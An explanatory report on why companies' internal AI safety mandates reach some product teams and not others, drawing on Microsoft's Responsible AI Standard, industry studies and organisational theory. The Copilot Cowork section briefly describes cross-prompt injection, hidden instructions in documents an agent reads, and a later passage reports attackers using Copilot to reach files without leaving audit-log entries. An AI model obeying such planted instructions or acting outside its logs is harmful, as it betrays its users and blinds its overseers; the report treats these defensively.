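# Why internal AI safety mandates are unevenly adopted inside companies

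## What is an internal AI safety mandate, and how does it reach a product team?

An internal AI safety mandate is a company's rule for how its staff must build, test and release AI products. One mandate might require engineers to write down, before they start coding, who could be harmed. Another might require them to test a chatbot against attempted misuse, or to log every action of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending email instead of only producing text. Some mandates put laws like the European Union's AI Act into practice, and others come from a company's own published principles. In both cases, the company has to get its staff to follow the rules, and some teams follow them more fully than others.

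A mandate calls for a safeguard, which is a concrete measure in the form of a test, filter, log or review. The safeguard is put in place by the product team, meaning the engineers, data scientists and managers who build and release one product or feature. The governance team is the central staff who write the mandates and help or check the product teams. That check is often a launch review, a sign-off that a team needs before release. A team that cannot comply may ask for an exception, which is recorded permission not to follow the mandate. A team that skips the mandate without asking is out of compliance.

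Coverage is the share of systems needing a safeguard that have it working. Suppose a company runs 200 chatbots that need a content filter. Engineers have installed it on 180, but a wrong setting stops it from blocking anything on 20 of those. Coverage is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, though a list of installations would show 90 per cent. If the 20 chatbots with no filter have exceptions and the company leaves them out of the count, the figure rises to 160 out of 180, or 89 per cent, even though no more users are protected.

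### From principle to evidence

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's rulebook for its AI systems, shows how a broad promise turns into work for engineers. The first version dates from 2019, and Microsoft (2022) published the numbered requirements of the second. The company has since rebuilt the Standard, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the current version.

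At Microsoft, the mandate starts with six principles. The one on accountability, in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, is a single sentence: "People should be accountable for AI systems." An engineer can agree with that and still not know what to build. The next step is policy, which establishes who decides what. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the Office of Responsible AI, the company's governance team, sets company-wide policies, defines the governance structure and reviews sensitive uses. A council under President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott gives the programme senior backing, and a committee of the board oversees it.

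The written standard then divides each principle into goals, which define what upholding it means, and requirements, which define how to do it. Goal A5 of the 2022 text, under accountability, is that AI systems "include capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". This goal has seven requirements, under which the product team names the people who will oversee the system, works out what they need to see and do (including when and how to interrupt it), and builds those elements where it can. The team also picks a method for testing whether people can exercise that oversight in realistic conditions, sets release criteria, and runs the test on a near-release version. If the system misses a criterion, the team agrees with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap.

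Microsoft's current version sorts requirements by situation. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers the AI applications it uses from other firms. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application. Scenario requirements apply only to certain cases, such as agents, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) or chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations. Each team therefore has to work out which requirements apply to it.

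Microsoft uses a workflow tool to apply its responsible AI requirements to product teams. Staff describe the procedure in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a March 2026 article about the company's own IT organisation. During design, the engineering team registers its system in a portal and names the champion who will review it. A champion is a member of a product group who promotes responsible AI work there and, at Microsoft, also reviews impact assessments. The team also fills in a form, and its answers determine which reviews and requirements apply. Before launch, the team opens a release assessment, in which it documents the system's data, its potential harms and the measures against them. Specialists from the Office of Responsible AI, Security, Privacy and other teams also take part for sensitive uses and for generative AI.

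Microsoft has reduced the risk questions on that first form to a few factual ones that employees can answer without special training, and has added quality control to catch releases that end up on the wrong route. But a team that never opens the portal receives no list of requirements, and a wrong answer can remove a safeguard from the list before anyone has discussed it.

The mandate led to product changes in the case of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does similar tasks inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Because Cowork acts on its own, it qualified for a Sensitive Use review, the extra scrutiny Microsoft gives to systems with potentially serious effects on people. The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. One of the main risks they identified was cross-prompt injection, in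 which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The product team ran its own evaluations and added safeguards, including an approval step. Cowork must get the user's explicit consent before any action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This step is a form of the human control that goal A5 describes, though the exception for prior permission narrows it.

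The evidence that the team did all this is the evaluation results, the review records, and a public "application card" on the product's uses and limits. Microsoft also released Cowork in stages, first to a limited programme in March 2026 and then to customers generally in June, partly to confirm that the safeguards worked in real use. Its published account reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks but gives no scores, so outsiders can tell that the tests took place but learn little about how well the product did. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft design for governing AI systems in operation. Its four functions are policy, control, visibility and proof, so it follows much the same path.

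Evidence that a safeguard exists does not show that it works. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to reach files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Logs, the central record of activity across Microsoft 365. A reviewer who checked only whether the product had a log would have marked the requirement as met. Microsoft had a second logging system that did capture the activity. The company analysed more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

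Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews, between July 2025 and June 2026. These counts don't show coverage, because the 2026 report doesn't say how many systems should have been reviewed. Microsoft also reports that 99 per cent of employees completed its latest business-conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, but this doesn't show what their products do.

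In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) call the step from company policy to a team's daily practice the "last mile", a delivery term for the disproportionately hard final stretch to each address. They worked inside an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. The firm was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but this did not automatically make developers aware of the requirements in the EU's AI Act. The certificate confirms that an organisation has processes for governing AI, while the Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. The study covers one small firm, where Jarvers was both governance officer and researcher, but the difference between certifying an organisation's processes and meeting requirements for each system also applies to large companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in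 2026* (2026) reports the same certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Across 161 studies of industry practice, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) finds that the work has become more professional, but the people who do it often still lack training and organisational support.

### Four kinds of mandate

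Mandates differ in what they require of a team, which affects what anyone can check afterwards. Microsoft's 2022 text includes examples of all four kinds.

| What the mandate demands | Example | What a checker can look at |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Complete an impact assessment early in development (A1.1) | Whether the form exists, and whether its contents are true |
| A judgement | Secure all required approvals from reviewers before development starts (A1.2) | Who approved, when, and on what information |
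| A test result | Evaluate the system for reliable and safe behaviour before release (RS1.7) | The scores, the test data and the version under test |
| A technical measure in the product | Label images, audio and video as AI-made if people will use them outside the system (T3.2) | The product itself |

Most real mandates mix these. Six of the seven requirements under goal A5 call for something in writing, and only A5.3 directs the team to build anything. Reviewers who never see the code need documents to read. But a team can complete a form without changing its product, whereas it can meet a requirement to label images only by adding the labels. How much a passing test result means depends heavily on who sets the pass mark. Under A5.5 the product team defines its own release criteria, so two teams can both satisfy the requirement with very different standards.

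In the 2022 text, A5.7 comes closest to an exception for systems that miss those criteria. The team consults its reviewers, and for sensitive uses the Office of Responsible AI, and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can close it. A5.7 does not require the team to delay the release. Other rules are stricter. When a sensitive use has extra quality requirements and the system cannot meet the criteria, RS3.4 gives the decision to the Office of Responsible AI. Under the current Deployer Chapter, an application in a restricted category cannot go ahead.

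Companies have three main ways to get a mandate followed. They can write a standard that sets out what engineers must do and rely on engineers to follow it. They can have someone outside the team audit the evidence. In SOC 2, for example, an outside auditor signs an opinion on a service company's description of its security controls. They can also build the safeguard into the tools as a default, so that engineers get it unless they remove it. Google goes further with Safe Coding, designing languages, libraries and frameworks so that engineers cannot easily write certain kinds of unsafe code.

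### Why a few gaps matter

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 teams must each adopt the same safeguard and that each independently has a 97 per cent chance of complying. On average, three teams will not comply, and the chance that all 100 do is about 5 per cent (0.97^100). For an even chance of full compliance, each team would need to reach 99.3 per cent, and for a 95 per cent chance, 99.95 per cent. Applied to Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, the hypothetical 97 per cent rate would leave about 75 releases out of compliance.

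The weak assumption here is that teams fail independently. They share managers, deadlines and software, so their failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, all 100 teams rely on one shared filter that works with probability 0.97. The expected number of unprotected products is still three, but there is a 97 per cent chance that every product is protected and a 3 per cent chance that none is.

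How much three gaps matter depends on the harm. Some harms shrink in proportion to coverage. If 97 of 100 equally popular image tools label their output, 97 per cent of the images carry a label, and raising coverage to 99 per cent removes two-thirds of the unlabelled ones. But tools are rarely equally popular. If the three without labels serve 40 per cent of users, labelling covers 97 per cent of teams but only 60 per cent of users.

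Other harms can result from a single team's failure to comply. An agent with access to a company's email and files, and no approval step, can leak confidential data however careful the other 99 teams have been. If each team has a 97 per cent chance of complying, and each non-compliant team has a one-in-ten chance of causing such a leak within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26 per cent. Raising compliance to 99 per cent cuts this to about 10 per cent. Better coverage helps much less against attackers who search for unprotected systems and exploit any that exist, because a leak then occurs whenever at least one team fails to comply. The chance of that is 95 per cent at 97 per cent compliance and 63 per cent at 99 per cent.

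## How uneven is adoption, and how do we know?

Practitioners at many companies have told researchers that AI safeguards reach some product teams and not others. None of the main studies reports coverage for a whole company, so they don't show whether a typical required test is missing from 5 per cent of systems or half. The studies provide better evidence on how company rules have changed, which gaps recur, and where inside companies those gaps occur.

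### Formal rules have spread, but the work still has low priority

The broadest evidence comes from the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar matters. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, that studied people working on AI in industry, and excluded papers that only proposed a tool. Interest in the subject grew quickly, with two of the papers dating from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

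In the earlier papers, responsible AI work depended mostly on individuals who cared about it. Developers discovered bias by chance, or began a fairness check after a chat with a colleague. Papers published since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineer or policy analyst, and established procedures for testing models. Companies have turned voluntary principles into compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some have set up steering committees. Documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. In one study, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a trend than comparing two different groups, though the evidence is still their impressions.

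More than 120 of the 161 papers nevertheless report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and evaluations squeezed into whatever time the product schedule leaves. Some said they had checked a system for bias only superficially and would have gone deeper with more time. Deng and colleagues also count more than 100 papers in which practitioners found the available guidelines and tools too general for their products.

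The 120 papers, three-quarters of the total, show that the problem is common and has lasted for years, but the count cannot be converted into a rate of non-compliance among companies or product teams. A paper counts once whether two of its interviewees raised the problem or all of them did, and several papers may describe the same large company. Many of the interviewees do responsible AI work themselves, so they have good reason to notice when it lacks support.

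The papers' methods add to this difficulty. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore relies almost entirely on what practitioners said about their work, and an engineer may sincerely believe that a filter is working when it is not.

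The participants are also mostly Western. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, and the review is inconsistent about the share of studies with US participants, giving about 80 per cent in one passage and 38 per cent in another. Most of the papers concern older predictive systems, so the review has little on generative AI or on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers of the kind they were reviewing. The finding about low priority is unflattering to the industry, so the company affiliation doesn't seem to have softened it.

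### Differences between teams

Observation avoids some weaknesses of interviews because researchers can compare what people say with what they do. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation for about 22 hours before designing and testing a remedy based on stories of AI harm. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions where a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers.

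The organisation's governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, and it coached data scientists and followed their progress. Yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the team was invited. One data scientist filled in the part of a system design template that helped her trace her data sources but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied, and by then the assessment could do little to change the main design decisions. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately replied that there were none.

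The study is weaker evidence about rules that a company enforces. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory, which suggests she regarded them as optional. However, data scientists completed minimal tasks when their managers asked them directly. The researchers could not record the meetings, saw little of the work done outside them, and studied a single organisation. Their paper appeared after the review's cut-off date, so it adds to the 161 studies. Three of its authors also worked on the review, however.

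Two earlier interview studies examine the same problem from the perspective of AI ethics staff, whose job resembles that of a governance team. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. These staff usually had no authority to change a product, so they relied on persuasion. They worked closely with product staff who took an interest, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Their help therefore went to the teams that welcomed it, which may not be the teams with the greatest risks.

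One interviewee, a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed launches. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of the business, for racial bias in its algorithms. His account illustrates why interviewing only product managers would give too favourable a picture, since a manager who never consults the fairness team will hear of few fairness problems.

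Interviews with ethics staff may instead understate adoption. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have had stronger grievances than the rest. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the interviews contain little from product teams about why they skipped a safeguard.

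### Differences between business units and companies

Adoption also varies between divisions of large companies. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, assessed a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. The paper does not name the company, but five of its nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury-goods group, and the other four are at Stanford University. Each business unit had its own data infrastructure and made its own decisions about AI. A group-wide charter of principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy formally applied to every unit, and each unit had to work out how to comply.

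The researchers interviewed staff and reviewed documents between June 2024 and May 2025, and found "highly variable adoption" of the group's guidance. Some units included fairness measures when they evaluated their models, while others looked only at performance. Units were also inconsistent in comparing demographic groups. Teams documented their work in more or less depth depending on their expertise, their resources and how risky they thought their system was. Practice also differed by region and business function, and staff in marketing, forecasting and customer service worked with different assumptions about acceptable risk.

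Some of this variation is sensible, because a sales forecast raises different concerns from a system that chooses which customers see an offer, and consent law differs between countries. To tell reasonable adaptation from neglect, an assessor would need to know which safeguards each system required and then inspect it. The researchers had no access to code or system data, and they did not report how many units met each expectation. Company staff selected the systems, giving priority to heavily used and high-risk ones. The study therefore shows that units under one charter did different things, but not how many systems lacked safeguards they needed.

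Companies also differ in whether they require a safeguard at all. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Five had 80,000 to 300,000 employees, and three had 300 to 3,000. At companies with mature programmes, product teams had to pass an AI review before release, much as they did for privacy and security. Named people approved each stage, and senior leaders sometimes challenged the evidence, for instance when they suspected a team had picked only its best results. These procedures were especially common for products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk.

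At companies with newer programmes, ethics staff had to look for products to work on. They tended to work with product teams that had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. A manager at one company described a plan to begin with 20 high-priority products and extend the same work to every product team over five years. Such a plan leaves coverage uneven for years by design, which may be the right choice if the 20 products carry most of the risk. An outsider who saw only the coverage figure could not tell this plan from a failure to enforce a company-wide rule.

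Even a required review did not guarantee that a product would change. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more influence over measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist, at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures, joined an important project three months before launch and was told that the findings would not change the launch date. At another company, engineers could see a fairness measure on the platform they used to compare product versions, but they did not necessarily act on it.

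Both interview studies may be among the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, since they fall within the review's period and subject. They add detail about how adoption becomes uneven, but they should not count as independent confirmation of the review's totals.

Deng and colleagues report, from a handful of studies, that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to secure time and money for work on safeguards. People in small firms recognised the value of testing for bias or explaining a model's output, but the pressure to survive left little room for either. This evidence concerns resources and doesn't establish that small companies have fewer safeguards. A start-up with one product and ten developers may still achieve full coverage more easily than a multinational with hundreds of systems, because one person can check everything.

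The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied had certified governance processes despite its small size. Within one team there, adoption varied from one requirement to another, which a single compliance score would have hidden. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and asked the developers to assess them in a workshop. The developers thought that some matched what they already wanted for the product and that their existing practice satisfied others. They gave priority to requirements that helped users or made development easier, and regarded those meant mainly for verification as box-ticking.

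### Employees who break AI rules are a separate problem

Surveys of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval, give much more exact percentages, but they measure a different behaviour. An accountant who pastes customer data into a public chatbot breaks a rule about using AI, and the company may lose control of its own data. A product team that releases a chatbot without the required test breaks a mandate about building AI, and the chatbot may harm anyone who uses it. Measuring compliance with the mandate also requires counting the systems covered, which a survey of employees doesn't do.

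The most substantial recent survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which includes more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Two commercial surveys from 2026 are narrower. The software company PagerDuty commissioned a survey of office staff outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, as reported in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The rates these surveys report depend heavily on the question asked.

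| Survey | Respondents | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | Has put company information into a public AI tool | 48% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff | Has used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| HRD, on Lenovo's survey | 6,000 employees | Uses AI without oversight from the IT department | Up to one-third |

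Use without oversight does not necessarily break a rule, and someone who has broken a rule once may not do so regularly, so it would be wrong to average these figures or treat the difference between them as a trend.

In the Melbourne survey, inappropriate use, such as uploading sensitive information, was most common among employees who said their organisation banned generative AI, at 67 per cent. The figure was 56 per cent where a policy guided its use, 38 per cent among employees who did not know whether a policy existed, and 33 per cent where there was none. The survey report suggests that bans may be ineffective, but organisations could also have introduced bans because their staff were already uploading sensitive data, and people who use AI heavily may be more likely to know the policy. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations. It does show that breaches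 can be widespread even where a policy exists.

Many employees do not know the rules. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 34 per cent of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. Only 21 per cent said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, although 78 per cent of executives wanted to discipline unapproved use. Managers can also undermine a policy. The Journal of Accountancy reports a survey in which 57 per cent of employees using unapproved tools said their direct managers knew about it and supported it. Head office may therefore see individual disobedience where a department sees normal practice.

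Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, analysed 98 interviews from a software company, nearly all with members of 11 teams. Of the 65 people who answered a question about AI policy, 41 knew of no policy and 18 said there was one but were unclear about the details. Only six said they knew the policy and followed it. Frequent users were only slightly better informed, with 31 of the 36 who used AI most often unaware of a policy or unclear about it. The study does not establish that the company had a policy, and its questions were about the use of AI tools, not safeguards in the company's products.

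Verì's figures also show how easily small samples can exaggerate differences between teams. In the ten teams that answered the same questionnaire, the share of frequent users ranged from one person in five to five in seven. But if everyone had the same 55 per cent chance of being a frequent user, roughly the overall rate, a group of five would still contain at most one frequent user about one time in eight. Such a result is therefore unsurprising among ten small teams. A company that ranks its product teams by compliance will have the same problem if each team has only a few systems.

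### How rules can multiply while coverage stands still

Organisation researchers use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work, or between that work and its purpose. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school whose head introduces a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Both forms appeared in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. The data scientist who skipped the template's fairness section left a gap between policy and work. The team that filled in its templates for clients did so too late for the paperwork to serve its purpose.

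A company can therefore become more formal quickly, because publishing a policy, appointing a governance team and announcing a review take only a few central decisions. Coverage, however, changes one system at a time. The multinational's charter applied to every business unit from the start, but in 2024 the group was still developing a central way to check compliance.

Growth in the number of AI systems can widen the gap even when a company completes more reviews. Suppose 100 systems need a review in one year and the company reviews 60. The next year, 300 systems need one and the company reviews 150. The governance team can truthfully report two and a half times as many reviews, but coverage has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent and the number of unreviewed systems has risen from 40 to 150.

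The law can also reward companies for formal procedures alone. Deng and colleagues draw a parallel with American anti-discrimination law, whose vague requirements led employers to create personnel offices and procedures. Courts then accepted these as evidence of good faith, even where treatment of employees had not changed. Other researchers have described something similar in privacy. Deng and colleagues think the same pattern may be emerging in responsible AI, though they offer this as a warning, not an established result.

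A more hopeful reading is that adoption is uneven because it is at an early stage. Some of the required reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues describe began as optional. Ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part, improved the process as they went, and later won senior leaders' support for making it compulsory. If other companies follow the same path, practice may catch up with policy. The review partly supports this view, since papers from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated staff. But complaints about low priority have continued alongside the new roles and policies. To settle this, researchers would have to follow the same product teams for several years and check their systems as well as their forms.

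## Why do some teams comply and others not?

Two product teams can work under the same mandate and governance team, yet only one builds the safeguard. Organisation theory, economics and research on computer security each offer an explanation. Observation of AI teams suggests another, that engineers often think a rule is meant for someone else's product. These explanations overlap, but they differ on which teams are likely to fall behind and what would help.

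### Rules adopted for the sake of appearances

The idea of decoupling goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The two sociologists asked why organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures when researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. They argued that organisations adopt formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion expect it, and not only because it coordinates work, which was the usual explanation. The structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work.

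Following a general rule may waste time or make no sense in a particular job, and Meyer and Rowan argue that strict enforcement would produce "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So the organisation keeps the rule and lets daily work vary. Managers delegate to professionals, set vague goals and inspect little, and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. They think committed staff often make things work informally, in ways the official procedure would not allow.

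A company gets much of the benefit of an AI review process, with customers and regulators, from announcing it. Meyer and Rowan's theory therefore predicts that practice will lag most where outsiders can't easily inspect the result. They contrast cars, which customers and governments can examine one by one, with schooling, whose product is much harder to judge. By the same logic, engineers would be more likely to follow a rule to label AI-made images than a rule to think carefully about who might be harmed.

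The theory is less helpful in explaining which teams inside one company fall behind. Meyer and Rowan were describing organisations within an industry when they wrote of "much diversity in actual practice". Applying the idea to product teams requires treating head office as the outside world that each team must satisfy. Their article is also a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it proposes studies but does not report one.

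Later fieldwork supports the view that outside pressure alone does not determine how companies respond. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, it could be deliberate or unplanned. One AI team might knowingly file an empty risk assessment, while another writes a good one that goes out of date because nobody has the job of revising it. Both lower coverage equally, but a threat of punishment is likely to help only with the first team.

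Decoupling theory usually assumes that the people who make a rule want others to follow it. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions that assumption. If a company's leaders privately expect only the paperwork, a team that files the form and releases on time is doing what they expect. Staff can learn what leaders want by watching what happens when a safeguard might delay a launch.

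A team can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's goal. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which Bromley and Powell consider more common and more consequential. For example, a chatbot team could run every required bias test and leave its users no safer, because the tests are in English and most of the users write in Spanish. Bromley and Powell associate this gap with activities whose link to results is hard to see. Organisations that try to monitor such activities develop more complicated internal structures, continually reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals.

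The teams with this problem may well be the most diligent, so they would rank highest on compliance. Efforts to close the gap between policy and practice can make the problem worse, because the easiest rules to enforce are uniform and simple to check, and a uniform test will suit some products badly.

### Effort goes to the tasks that count

Economists explain the same unevenness through incentives. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. The pay scheme affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

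The mechanism takes only a little algebra. Suppose an engineer spends t₁ hours on product features, which the employer can measure, and t₂ hours on safety work, which it cannot. The engineer earns a fixed wage plus a rate α for each hour's worth of features, and the personal cost of effort, C, depends only on total hours. The engineer therefore chooses the hours that maximise

αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour takes the same effort on either task, but only an hour spent on features raises the engineer's pay. Any positive α therefore pushes t₂ to zero. If α is zero, the engineer has no reason to favour features. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so an engineer on a flat wage still puts in some hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this type is a flat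 wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a building contractor, whose client can easily measure the completion date but not the attention to detail.

Release dates and user numbers are easier to measure than harms that never happened. The model therefore predicts that teams with the strongest delivery targets will be furthest behind, particularly on safeguards that are hard to measure. It also predicts that if a company adopts a poor measure of safety work, such as the number of risk assessments completed, teams will complete more assessments, possibly using time they would otherwise have spent thinking about the risks.

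Practitioners' accounts are consistent with this. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The most common problems they described included a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. At the start-up studied by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, a workshop was intended to reveal what governance requirements and product improvements had in common. Afterwards, seven of eight participants agreed that the two competed for time and resources.

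But the two kinds of work do not always compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive to the employer when effort on one task makes the other easier. The start-up's developers, for example, already wanted better records because customers often described errors incompletely. They installed one open-source monitoring tool, Langfuse, both to trace those errors and to meet the legal logging requirement. Pressure to improve a product may therefore speed up the adoption of safeguards that help engineers do their jobs while crowding out the rest.

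An employer can protect the neglected task by finding a way to measure and reward it, or by weakening the reward for the rival task. It can also restrict what the worker may do, for example by blocking a release until a test is complete. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe such restrictions as a substitute for incentive pay where performance is hard to assess. A third option is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A specialist safety-testing group would divide the work this way, but the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found that people who measure problems may have little power to get them fixed.

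### A limited supply of patience

People can also run out of willingness to follow rules, even rules they agree with. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. Their answers depended on the benefits and drawbacks they expected for themselves and saw for the organisation. In the researchers' view, people comply up to a certain point and then compliance declines, so managers should treat compliance like a financial budget and use it where it matters most.

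The burden of complying includes more than the time a task takes. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides based partly on this research, also lists mental effort, delay, the need to restart interrupted work, and the risk of being less productive. According to the slides, perceived burden matters more than measurable burden, and it builds up over tasks. An engineer may resent a ten-minute AI form because it is the fifth form that week.

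On this account, the teams with the most rules to follow fall behind. A health product might have to satisfy mandates on privacy, security, accessibility and medical safety before anyone adds one on AI. Risky products tend to attract more rules, so teams may run out of patience on the products that most need safeguards. Every trivial mandate also uses up effort that teams will need later for an important one.

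Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, criticise the common practice of writing security policies and punishing people who break them. Their analysis of interviews in which 126 employees gave reasons for not complying highlights a perceived conflict between security and productive work. These employees had to follow security rules in their own work, which differs from building a safeguard into a product. An employee usually bears the nuisance of a password rule alone and every day, whereas a product team makes a few large decisions per release, and its manager can make room for the work by adding a week or another engineer.

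### "There is nothing to worry about in this project"

The explanations so far assume that a team knows the rule applies to it. Some of the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed dismissed the subject before considering cost. The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly responsible, though their observations could not test this. Stories about AI bias concentrate on gender and race, so an engineer whose data includes neither may conclude the project is harmless and overlook privacy, physical safety or unfairness to other groups.

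If the paper is right, the teams slowest to comply will be those whose products, such as tools for sales forecasting or equipment maintenance, look remote from well-known scandals. In the paper's invented example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs, and the system gives low priority to the accessible lift because it is rarely used. The one employee who depends on that lift ends up trapped for hours. If asked whether the system handles sensitive personal data, a maintenance engineer could truthfully answer no.

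A team under pressure has a reason to decide that a safety rule doesn't concern it, and may come to believe this, so it is hard to tell a sincere belief from a convenient one. One way to find out is to make the safeguard take almost no time or effort. If the team then stops objecting, the objection was probably an excuse, but if it still considers the safeguard irrelevant and leaves it off, its belief is the reason.

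### A worked example

A simple cost-and-benefit calculation shows how these causes combine. The numbers are invented, with amounts in thousands of dollars. A team complies when

pL + b > c + dv

On the left, p is the chance that someone catches the omission, L is the penalty, and b is the team's own benefit from the safeguard. On the right, c is the engineering cost, d is the number of days the safeguard delays the release, and v is what the team loses for each day of delay. At the start, p = 0.2, L = 50, b = 3, c = 5, d = 10 and v = 2.

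| Situation | pL + b | c + dv | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 13 | 25 | Skips the safeguard |
| Checks improve, so p rises to 0.5 | 28 | 25 | Complies |
| A shared platform cuts c and d to 1 each | 13 | 3 | Complies |
| Faster reviews cut d to 3 | 13 | 11 | Complies |
| Another team, for which v is 0.5 | 13 | 10 | Complies |

Delay makes up 20 of the 25 on the cost side. To secure compliance, a company would have to catch more than 44 per cent of omissions if it relied on checks alone, or raise L from 50 to above 110 if it relied on penalties alone. Cutting the delay to under four days would also secure compliance, with no extra enforcement. The last row shows how one rule can produce uneven adoption even when teams have the same attitude. Both teams face the same checks, penalty and engineering work, but a day's delay costs one of them four times as much.

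Each explanation affects different terms in the formula. A company that mainly wants the appearance of control will keep p low. Strong delivery targets raise v. Having many other mandates to follow makes c seem larger than it is. An engineer who thinks the rule is irrelevant will set b to zero and probably assume that nobody will check.

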